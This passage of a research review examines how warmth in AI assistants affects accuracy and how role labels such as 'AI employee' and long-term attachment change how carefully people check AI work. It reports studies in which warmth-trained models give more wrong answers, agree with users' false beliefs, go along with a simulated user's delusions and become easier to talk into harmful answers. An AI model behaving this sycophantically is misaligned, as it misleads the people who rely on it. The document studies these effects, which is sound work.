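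People who are unsure are easier to sway. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants who started out less confident were more likely to switch to the assistant's view, though the experiment did not vary warmth. In Oleksa's thesis, the caring chatbot moved the less confident half of participants more than the formal one did (0.28 compared with 0.11). However, this was one of about sixteen exploratory comparisons, and the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

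The flood experiment counts against the tiebreaker account, because participants knew nothing about the fictional city and warmth still had no detectable effect on their decisions. Yazan and colleagues reply that participants may not have minded being uncertain, since a wrong decision had no consequences for them. The health workers' behavior also counts against the account, because they followed the Friend-Bot's bad advice in cases with little ambiguity.

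Users also have better ways than warmth to decide between conflicting answers. On the factual questions, participants most often looked for agreement between sources, which can strongly influence people even when it misleads them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, expert trivia teams rarely missed a correct suggestion from an AI teammate, but they missed 64.5% of correct suggestions when a second AI teammate repeated the team's own wrong answer. If tone matters mainly when nothing else settles the question, it should matter little for a column total, which the owner can check with a calculator, but could matter more for next year's sales forecast, which nobody can look up.

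## How training for warmth changes a model's own errors

In the experiments on factual questions and the flood budget, the researchers kept the assistant's facts or arguments the same and changed only its style, to isolate how people react to warmth. Companies, however, make an assistant friendlier by training or instructing the model to be friendly. The model then writes every answer itself, so the content can change along with the tone.

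Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of warmth training on five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to make each of the 3,667 replies warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. The warmer style included empathy, validation, informal language and words such as "we". They then trained each model further (fine-tuned it) on the rewritten conversations until its own replies had the same style. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models seemed warmer.

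The original and warm versions then answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, medical problems and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

Training for warmth raised error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points. A model that had been wrong 10% of the time would then be wrong about 17% of the time, a relative increase of 74%. Across the four tasks, the relative increase averaged 60.3%. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, which must describe particular models or conditions because it is well above the average.

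### Sad users and mistaken users

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked the same questions with an extra sentence about the user's mood, their relationship with the model, or the stakes. In some versions the user also stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
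| The question alone | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's stated belief, correct or not, explains only part of the 11 points. In the same analysis, the warm models made 6.8 points more errors even when the user expressed no belief or emotion, so the false belief added about four points. Sadness added about four and a half. Most of the extra errors would therefore also occur with users in a neutral mood who have no opinion.

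The business owner could easily write the worst kind of message, telling the assistant that it has been an awful week and that the loan surely counts as revenue. A warm model can go wrong without flatly asserting a falsehood, as an example in the Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026) of the research, published under the same title, shows. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, the model might answer that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

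### Checking that warmth was the cause

Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for general damage. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that the small Llama lost 8.6 percentage points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A company that ran only these tests would probably have concluded the new style was harmless. It is still unclear why accuracy fell on some factual questions and not on others. The researchers suggest that the trade-off between warmth and accuracy appears mainly in open-ended replies.

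Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors to 6.99 points.

In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the conditions. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the cold rewrites may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth, so the comparison doesn't prove that warmth alone caused the warm models' higher error rates.

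Finally, they instructed three of the original models to be warm instead of training them to be. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it did with training, but it still dropped by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the large Llama when users stated a false belief.

### The reply: warmth or forgetting?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the errors came mainly from the training data. A model trained on long, casual conversations may get worse at short factual questions, whatever their tone. To test this, they built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and used it to fine-tune three models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on the original replies, which had no added tone, and another on warm rewrites.

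The table shows how far each score changed from the untrained model's, in percentage points. The first number is for the version with no added tone, and the second is for the warm version. A minus sign means the score fell, so the model got worse.

| Test | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −2 |
| Trivia | −2, −6 | −5, −9 | −14, −5 |
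| Medical knowledge | −2, −3 | −3, −4 | −10, −9 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16, −8 | +32, +34 | −26, −11 |

The models usually got worse, but the warm versions did no worse overall than the neutral ones. The warm versions scored 2.4 points higher on average over the twelve comparisons, and the DeepSeek model accounted for nearly all of that difference. From this table alone, Ibrahim and colleagues could not have attributed the decline to warmth.

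It is hard to reconcile with the cold models, though, which learned from the same kind of conversations and kept their accuracy. Shi and colleagues do not discuss those models in their main text, although the preprint they were replying to, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), already included cold versions of two models.

One possible explanation is that Shi and colleagues trained their models more intensively. They used nearly five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was twice as high as for the open models in the original study. They also used only small models. The small Llama, the only model in both studies, was the one whose general knowledge declined in the original study, which did not include a cold version of it. The claim of forgetting is therefore most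 convincing for small models.

The neutral version is also an imperfect control. It learned from ChatGPT's original replies, while the warm version learned from rewrites, and rewriting may have changed more than the tone. The warm and cold models in the original study both learned from rewrites.

The reply adds little on sycophancy. Its test used opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research, which have no agreed right answer. Before warmth training, the models already chose the answer that matched the user's view between 93% and 97% of the time, so the training could hardly make them more sycophantic.

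Other results in the reply suggest that warmth does matter. Shi and colleagues gave the original study's instructions to be warm to two models that had not been trained for warmth. GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, and the small Llama's score on misconceptions fell from 74.3% to 57.9%. Forgetting can't explain these drops, because instructions don't change the model itself. When the instructions put accuracy first and asked for warmth only where appropriate, the scores were 73.0% and 79.9%. Part of the difference may come from mentioning accuracy, which the warm instructions did not do. Strict marking also penalised paraphrased answers, which may have exaggerated the fall in the trivia score. But the same warm instructions raised the small Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%.

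Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set from tasks like those in their tests. They made one version in which every reply was warm and another in which the tone varied: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. This time, training on uniformly warm replies did little harm to factual scores, but it made all three models less honest under pressure. They scored 7 to 29 percentage points lower on honesty than the models trained on varied tones.

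The reply therefore narrows the original finding without refuting it. Making a model warmer does not necessarily make it less accurate, and some of the errors that follow fine-tuning may be unrelated to tone. The risk comes mainly from applying warmth to every answer, including those that should correct the user. This is compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' claim, since they say that other ways of producing warmth might not have the same effect.

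### Tests on other models

A post on the forum LessWrong, *emergent sycophancy*, reports a partial replication on GPT-4o with the neutral control that Shi and colleagues wanted. The author trained separate versions on neutral, warm and cold replies to the same 2,500 questions, then tested them in conversations with a simulated user who became increasingly deluded. The warm version went along with the delusions more than the neutral one did, and the cold version went along with them less. This support is modest because the test used only nine conversation scripts, and the author thought the transcripts felt more similar than different.

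The author had trouble reproducing the original result on false beliefs. When the simulated user asserted a wrong answer, the model's answers improved about as often as they got worse. Some test questions were also dubious. In one, a model could lose marks for mentioning the superstition about opening an umbrella indoors without adding that you might knock something over. The author did not have the original code or data, so this failure is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect, but not strong evidence against it.

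The kind of warmth also mattered in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026). Generic warm training made two of four small models easier to talk into harmful answers, while training on warm replies written to calm disagreeable users made all four harder to persuade.

No published replication appears to cover the most capable current assistants. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other models in these tests are mostly small. Companies now train assistants in more elaborate ways, which could remove the problem or hide it from the usual tests.

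### Why warmth brings agreement with it

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns from human writing may learn both together. Companies also train models on human ratings, and raters may prefer a pleasant wrong answer to an unwelcome right one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that training on such ratings increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those rated highly. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 possible replies agree with the user's mistake, but 6 of the 10 best-rated replies do. Training the model to produce more replies like the best-rated ones will then make it agree more often, even if nobody intended to reward agreement.

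Developers may be able to separate warmth from sycophancy if the two merely occur together in the data. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) tested this on Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, by strengthening or weakening the internal patterns that correspond to each trait. Strengthening warmth barely changed sycophancy, which went from 85.0 to 84.5 out of 100, but sycophancy was already so high that it could hardly have risen. Weakening sycophancy lowered it to 46.0, but warmth also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. A method that adjusted the two patterns separately kept warmth at 43.0, with sycophancy at 51.5. Developers who reduce sycophancy may have to accept a somewhat cooler assistant, at least with this technique.

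The link also varies between models. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with users' opinions more often, but in the largest model they did so less often. Most models were also less sycophantic when playing a character than when answering as an ordinary assistant.

Some of the apparent link may come from the tests. *FIGS* (2026) describes warm replies that one scoring tool flagged as sycophantic even though the replies plainly told users they were at fault. This problem is less likely to affect Ibrahim and colleagues' main results, because their questions had right answers.

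### More errors, and more of them accepted

Training a model for warmth could harm users by making the model wrong more often and by making users more likely to accept its wrong answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a neutral assistant's answers are wrong and its user accepts 40% of those. The user then accepts 4 wrong answers in every 100. If 17% of a warm version's answers are wrong and the user accepts 50% of those, the user accepts 8.5 in every 100, more than twice as many.

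Users would accept 6.8 wrong answers if only the error rate rose, and 5 if only the acceptance rate rose. In this example, the model's own errors cause more of the harm than the user's reaction to its tone. A study that holds the answers constant would not measure the harm from those added errors.

The example assumes that the user is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. This is probably too optimistic, because an owner who already believes the loan counts as revenue has little reason to question an assistant that agrees. If 3 of the 17 wrong answers confirm what the user believed, and the user accepts 90% of those, the number of accepted wrong answers rises from 8.5 to 9.7.

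Users may not notice this sort of agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated a chatbot as more uncritically agreeable also found it more empathetic and trusted it no less. But they trusted a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious, so gushing may make users more wary than quiet agreement does.

Users should be more suspicious of the warm version because its answers are wrong more often. Under Peh and colleagues' rule for reviewers, with equal stakes, the strength of evidence needed to treat an answer as wrong falls from a factor of 9 for the neutral assistant to about 5 for the warm one. If warmth makes users more accepting, it moves them in the wrong direction.

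None of these studies measured both a warm model's errors and how users respond to them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without users, while Yazan and colleagues showed users answers with predetermined errors. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes the closest study, which evaluated 11 models and ran three experiments with 2,405 people. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the study did not examine factual errors caused by warmth. Researchers could measure the combined effect by giving people either the original or the warm version of the same model and counting how many wrong answers each group acts on.

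## How "teammate" and "employee" labels affect human review

A software company could sell the same loan assistant as an AI tool for spreadsheets or as "Alex, your new finance associate". The second description uses a role label, which doesn't require any warmth. Alex might never say "we" or ask how the owner is coping, but the owner might still check its table less carefully than if it were sold as a tool, because people don't usually redo a colleague's work.

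Products often combine a friendly tone with a job title, and these give users different reasons to stop checking an assistant's work. The tone suggests that the assistant means well, while the title suggests that someone other than the user is responsible for the work and perhaps for any errors in it.

### Errors with automated aids

Psychologists studying aviation asked a version of this question long before language models existed. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

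The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Students who had the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7 for the others. A good but imperfect assistant could likewise improve the owner's loan application overall while leaving in a few errors that the owner would have caught alone.

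Afterwards, the students with the aid rated how far it had let them "off-load responsibility". Those who gave higher ratings tended to have made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (0.66). This is an early hint that people check less when a task no longer feels like theirs. But the analysis covered only 39 people, and students who had followed the aid a lot may just have been describing what they did. The belief that the aid made them more accurate correlated almost as strongly with both kinds of error (0.44 and 0.59), so the results don't separate handing over responsibility from trusting the aid's ability.

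In a second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they were not watching full-time, but a colleague who reviews a loan application usually has other work too. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions also made no difference. Training that explained both kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

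Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that holding some of them accountable for their performance made no significant difference to their errors. In a later analysis, however, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so the feeling may not be the cause. Still, the results suggest that making people formally responsible does not guarantee that they feel responsible.

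### The first computer teammates

None of these aids had a role label. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) predicted that people would form a team with a computer, based on the theory that people apply social rules to computers. They tested this with 56 participants. Those who were told that they and the computer were interdependent came to regard it as a teammate, saw it as more similar to themselves, and were more open to its influence. The researchers reported that being on a team with a computer had the same effects as being on a team with a person.

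This finding started the debate about labels, but it leaves the question about errors open, because being open to a teammate's influence helps when the teammate is right and does harm when it is wrong. The result also depended on interdependence. An owner who shares a task and its outcome with an assistant might come to see it as a teammate, but the title "finance associate" alone might have no effect. This 1996 study of 56 people is also weak evidence about how people treat assistants now, because the politeness experiment from the same research programme failed to replicate.

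### Putting AI on the organisation chart

Some companies now do much more than give their AI a friendly name. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary AI employee called Heath Ledger, which handles a finance department's invoices. It has a job title, a place on the team's workflow chart and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, writes approval memos and schedules routine payments, but a human manager must approve each payment before it goes out. The underlying technology may be the same as in a product another company calls a tool.

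The researchers, from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their employer listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The managers came from a commercial network of experts, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general.

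About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Everyone in a field received the same documents, but the researchers varied the stated author:

- The first group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool.
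- The second read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them.
- The third read that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

The main measure of review quality was F1. Managers also said whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. Nearly everyone said yes when asking had no consequences, so the researchers tied the choice to reward tickets. Managers who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

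Calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no significant average effect on the main outcomes. The results looked different among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the published standard errors, gives the probability of a difference at least this large between the two kinds of organisation if the label had the same effect in both.

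| Effect of "AI employee" compared with "AI tool" | All managers | No AI agents on charts | AI agents on charts | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.3 | +1.5 | −6.9 | .03 |
| Errors caught (recall) | −0.3 | +1.5 | −7.1 | .03 |
| Requests for another review, with a stake | +2.2 | −3.1 | +22.0 | .004 |
| Responsibility given to oneself | −1.5 | +0.5 | −9.3 | .06 |
| Responsibility given to the AI | +3.1 | +1.7 | +8.4 | .07 |

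In organisations with AI agents on their charts, managers had an average F1 of 0.44 when they believed a tool had produced the documents. When they believed an AI employee had, F1 was 6.9 points lower, a relative decline of about 16%. Recall fell from about 37 of every 100 errors to about 30, and requests for another review rose from 50% to 72%, a relative increase of 44%.

The 95% interval for the average effect runs from a fall of about 4 points in F1 to a rise of about 3, which rules out a large effect across all managers but not a modest one. If the owner's firm has never treated software as staff, this experiment's best estimate is that calling the assistant an employee would hardly change how carefully the owner checks.

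Wiles and colleagues think the label matters only where it is credible. Managers who have never seen software on an organisation chart may read "AI employee" as marketing and ignore it, while those who already work with software listed that way may treat its drafts as a subordinate's work.

### How reliable is the subgroup result?

Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the comparison within each kind of organisation is fair. They also asked about organisation charts before the experiment, so the labels could not have influenced those answers. But if 23% of the 813 managers came from organisations with AI on their charts, that group had only about 190 managers, or about 60 per label. The F1 results cover even fewer, because 100 of the 813 did not submit their reviewed documents.

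The figures in the March 2026 draft of the paper show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and make the effects look more certain. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the fall in F1 runs from almost zero to about 13 points. The evidence for the increase in requests for review is much stronger. That increase would remain significant after a strict correction for a dozen tests, while the fall in F1 would not remain significant after a correction for two.

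The draft reports 24 tests of whether the label's effect differed between the two kinds of organisation. Four are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The four overlap because F1 includes recall and another measure combines recall with requests for review, so they amount to two findings, one about catching errors and one about asking for help. The shift in responsibility, which is central to the draft's explanation, is not significant.

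Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned to examine this subgroup before seeing the data. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and the planned sample of about 790 but does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. A subgroup that researchers choose after seeing the data is much more likely to produce a false positive than one they choose in advance.

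Organisations with AI on their charts were also larger, and their managers were less senior on average. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or firm size could produce the same pattern, and none did. They did not report the same check for seniority, which could matter because junior managers may be more used to passing a doubtful document to someone else.

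The descriptions of the author also differed in more than job title. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. An assistant with six months on the team may seem more reliable than a new one. The tool group also read that they had produced the drafts themselves, whereas the others were reviewing someone else's drafts. The experiment therefore tested these differences together with the label, and the word "employee" may have contributed little to the result. When asked afterwards, about a quarter of the tool group misidentified the author, compared with about a tenth of the AI employee group, which may have weakened the contrast between the groups.

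The July 2026 version of the paper, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, still reports that the label barely affected most managers, but that error detection fell by about 16% where AI agents were already on org charts, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The main result therefore did not change in revision, although a later analysis of the same experiment is not a replication.

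### What happened to the null result

Several accounts of the experiment left out the average result, which was that recall fell by less than 1% across all the managers who submitted their reviews. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* cites a study of more than 1,200 managers and reports that they "identified 18% fewer errors" when the author was an AI employee. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, gives the same figure for "people". That figure is close to the fall in recall that the March draft gives for managers whose organisations had AI on their charts (7.1 points from 37%, or about 19%).

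Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also omits the subgroup and says that the AI employee group worried more about losing their jobs. The March draft found no such effect in the experiment. In the survey, managers whose leaders called AI a teammate were more worried about their jobs, but such leaders may differ from others in many ways. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article from MIT, reports the results more accurately, saying that the overall differences were not significant and that the large effect appeared only in the subgroup.

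Among companies with no AI on their org charts, renaming the software had an estimated effect of slightly improving how many errors reviewers caught, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't support the conclusion such a company might draw from the headlines, that its reviewers would catch a fifth fewer errors if it renamed its software.

### Someone else's job

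Nothing in the description of ALEX-3 made it sound caring. ALEX-3 did not encourage the managers, apologise to them or claim to be invested in the budget. If the label made some managers check less carefully, it was probably not because they felt affection for ALEX-3.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that the label shifted responsibility. In an interview with HCAMag, Wiles compares an AI tool to a spreadsheet. If you find a mistake in your spreadsheet, you think you made it, but if you start calling the spreadsheet Steve, you may think Steve made it. One manager told the researchers that when the AI gets something wrong, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

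On this account, the owner could feel no warmth towards the assistant and not trust it much, but still stop adding up the columns because the cash-flow table is now the finance associate's job. A study that measured only trust or perceived care would miss the effect. The requests for another review fit this explanation better than one based on trust, because managers who thought more highly of ALEX-3 should have asked for fewer extra reviews. They asked for more, and they were no more confident about signing off the documents.

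The evidence that responsibility shifts is still weak. Managers divided the responsibility after the review, so those who knew they had reviewed badly may have wanted to share the blame. Some may also have asked for another review because they realised how much they had missed.

The results for Alex, the human employee, are harder to explain. In organisations with AI on their org charts, managers took about 6 points less responsibility for Alex's drafts than for the tool's, but their F1 score was about 5 points higher. Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, taking less responsibility does not by itself make managers review less carefully.

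Wiles and colleagues reply that an AI employee differs from a human subordinate, whom a manager can train, discipline or reassign as part of the job. Managers may let an AI system take the blame even though it can't face any of these consequences, and then no one who can answer for the error is held responsible. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary whether the author could face consequences.

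The researchers also argue that their comparison with the human employee shows that managers did not respond this way to employees in general. But the comparison adds no new evidence, because it reruns the same statistical model with the human employee as the reference group. The estimates that matter are identical to the original ones, including the 8.4-point difference in F1 between the two kinds of organisation.

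### Is asking for another review a failure?

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that the managers were "passing the buck" and creating more work for other people. The extra work is a real drawback, but good oversight includes referring a case to someone else when unsure. These managers missed well over half the errors on average, so they had good reason to be unsure, and the reward favoured asking for help.

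By that standard, the AI employee label improved managers' decisions. In organisations with AI on their org charts, managers made the choice rewarded with tickets about half the time when the author was labelled a tool, and about two-thirds of the time when it was labelled an AI employee (calculated from the published coefficients). This doesn't necessarily mean they became better judges of their own work, because when most people should ask for help, almost anything that makes them ask more often will raise this score.

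Whether the finished documents would contain more errors depends on how many the second reviewer catches. Suppose the documents contain 100 errors and the number a manager misses doesn't affect how likely they are to ask for help. With the tool, managers catch 37 errors and pass on the documents half the time, so a second reviewer sees an average of 31.5 of the remaining 63. With the AI employee, managers catch 30 and pass on the documents 72% of the time, so a second reviewer sees an average of about 50 of the remaining 70.

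If the second reviewer catches 37% of the errors they see, as the first did with the tool, reviewers catch about 49 errors in each case. The number of errors left in the AI employee's documents depends on how good the second reviewer is. The main loss in this example is the time spent on 22 extra reviews per 100 managers.

Second reviewers may well be worse, though. The co-pilots in Skitka's experiment did not reduce errors, and a colleague who checks a budget after a manager may assume that the obvious mistakes are gone. The owner of a small firm may have no second reviewer, so if the label makes the owner check less, every extra error the owner misses goes to the bank.

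### Checking less without any bias

People can also check less for reasons unrelated to labels or partnership. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much of a task to delegate to an AI system and how much effort to spend verifying the result. Workers in the model correctly weigh the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, but the employer judges the outcome by a different standard, so some workers delegate more and check less than the employer would like.

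The model also predicts sudden changes in behaviour. If two workers differ only slightly in their ability to spot errors, one may verify the AI's work while the other accepts it unchecked. Better AI can make the problem worse for some workers by giving them a stronger reason to delegate.

A small shift in how responsible a manager feels could have a similarly abrupt effect. In an invented example, checking a page takes $7 of a manager's time. There is a 5% chance that the page contains an error, the manager would find it half the time, and a missed error costs the company $600. The check is therefore worth $15 to the company, but the manager counts only the share of the loss they feel responsible for. In the experiment, participants in organisations with AI on their charts accepted an average of 51% of the responsibility for a tool's drafts and roughly 42% for an AI employee's. A manager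 who accepts 51% values the check at $7.65 and does it, while one who accepts 42% values it at $6.30 and skips it.

A manager who reasons this way is responding to incentives, and would go back to checking if missing an error had worse consequences for them personally. This may not be enough, since holding the pilots accountable did not significantly improve their performance. The documents were identical, so the model can explain the labels' different effects only if the labels changed what managers believed about the drafts or about their own responsibility.

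Beliefs about competence are another part of the explanation. Antoine Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice, not a capability test* summarises an experiment in which company founders received either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI performance. The optimistic information raised their estimates of AI performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4. Founders with similar beliefs about AI's abilities still differed widely in how much they would delegate, so something besides perceived competence must also matter. That could be a sense of partnership, but it could as easily be their attitude to risk, the consequences of a mistake or how much they enjoy the work.

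The same uncertainty applies when people let a software agent act without approving each step. A programmer who approves every command in the first week and almost none by the sixth month may have come to see the agent as a colleague, but may also have learned which commands are safe, or have tests that catch most failures. Counting approvals can't distinguish these explanations. The kind of error that gets through is more informative, because a programmer who has learned where the agent is reliable should still check the commands it often gets wrong, while one who considers those commands the agent's job may not check them.

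## How weeks of use affect attachment and reliance

Most experiments on warmth and perceived care end within an hour, but a business owner might use the same assistant every working day for months, getting help with late invoices, a difficult client and worries about a bank meeting. The owner may grow attached to the assistant and may check its work less as a result. Researchers have tracked attachment over several weeks and even a year, but they have hardly studied how users' checking of an assistant's work changes over such periods.

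### Parasocial relationships with something that replies

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial interaction" in 1956 to explain why radio and television audiences felt that they knew the performers. A presenter chats to the camera as though to one person, and viewers respond as though they were part of the conversation. Later researchers distinguish parasocial interaction, which happens during a programme, from a parasocial relationship, which continues after it ends. Horton and Wohl thought that such bonds add to ordinary company for most people and replace it for a few.

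They describe the interaction as one-sided because the performer controls it and cannot respond to any particular viewer. Someone who watches every night for ten years is still a stranger to the performer. An assistant answers what the owner has just typed, may bring up last month's late invoice, and changes its tone on request. Unlike the viewer, the owner builds up a long record of apparently attentive replies, which can look like evidence of personal care.

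The relationship is still one-sided in what each party can give. Psychologist Ruo-Ning Li, who tested a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, says in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". The owner can do a favour for a human bookkeeper having a bad week, but not for the assistant. So theories about television and theories about friendship both fit assistants imperfectly, and neither can predict how attached people will become.

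### A month with an assistant that seeks a relationship

The most detailed evidence comes from two trials with a total of 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied how strongly a chatbot showed relationship-seeking behaviour, including humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signals of personal investment. Such a chatbot might tell a user, "I've been hoping you'd come back and tell me how the bank meeting went."

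Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control how relationship-seeking the language model Llama 3.1 70B was. A language model represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which its successive layers transform. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to those numbers at one layer. To make theirs, the team collected thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. A strength of +1 adds the whole vector, +0.5 adds half, 0 leaves the model unchanged and −1 subtracts the whole vector.

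Telling the model to be friendly would have been simpler, but participants could have undone that by asking it to behave differently. In simulations of such requests, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five strengths from −1 to +1, a topic (personal and emotional matters, or British policy debates), and a model that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who started stayed to the end. The other 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so comparing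 a month of use with a single session gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within either trial.

The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking model (+0.5 or +1) for a month with people who used a relationship-avoiding one (−0.5 or −1). All ratings are from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The assistant is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
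| Perceived understanding | +10.3 |
| The assistant is engaging | +7.4 |
| Separation distress (sadness that the conversations are over) | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| The assistant is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

Relationship-seeking affected whether people saw the assistant as a tool or a friend much more than it affected how useful they found it. On average, participants still considered it more of a tool than a friend. They felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, right after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but after four weeks it had made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health, which the researchers scored using standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection.

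These differences are between a distinctly warm model and a distinctly cold one, so making an ordinary assistant a little friendlier would probably have smaller effects. Steering the model toward warmth also made it more sycophantic. In tests over a slightly wider range of steering strengths than the trials used, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. Participants may have felt understood partly because the model agreed with them.

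Participants could easily tell whether their model had a memory, but having one mostly made no difference to how they felt about the model. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points higher for seeming to remember them than the others did. A friendly manner can apparently make people feel listened to even when the assistant has stored nothing.

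A month of use also changed what people believed about AI in general. In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, the relationship-seeking models raised belief that AI assistants really are conscious by 4.9 points. A single session had no significant effect on this belief a month later. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that humanlike design did not make a chatbot seem more conscious after a four-minute chat.

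### Moderate warmth had the largest effects

The effects peaked at a strength of +0.5, where people found the model most engaging, became most attached to it and were most inclined to see it as a friend. At +1 they liked it less and were less attached. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human, and suggest that claims of lived experience or a lot of emotion put people off.

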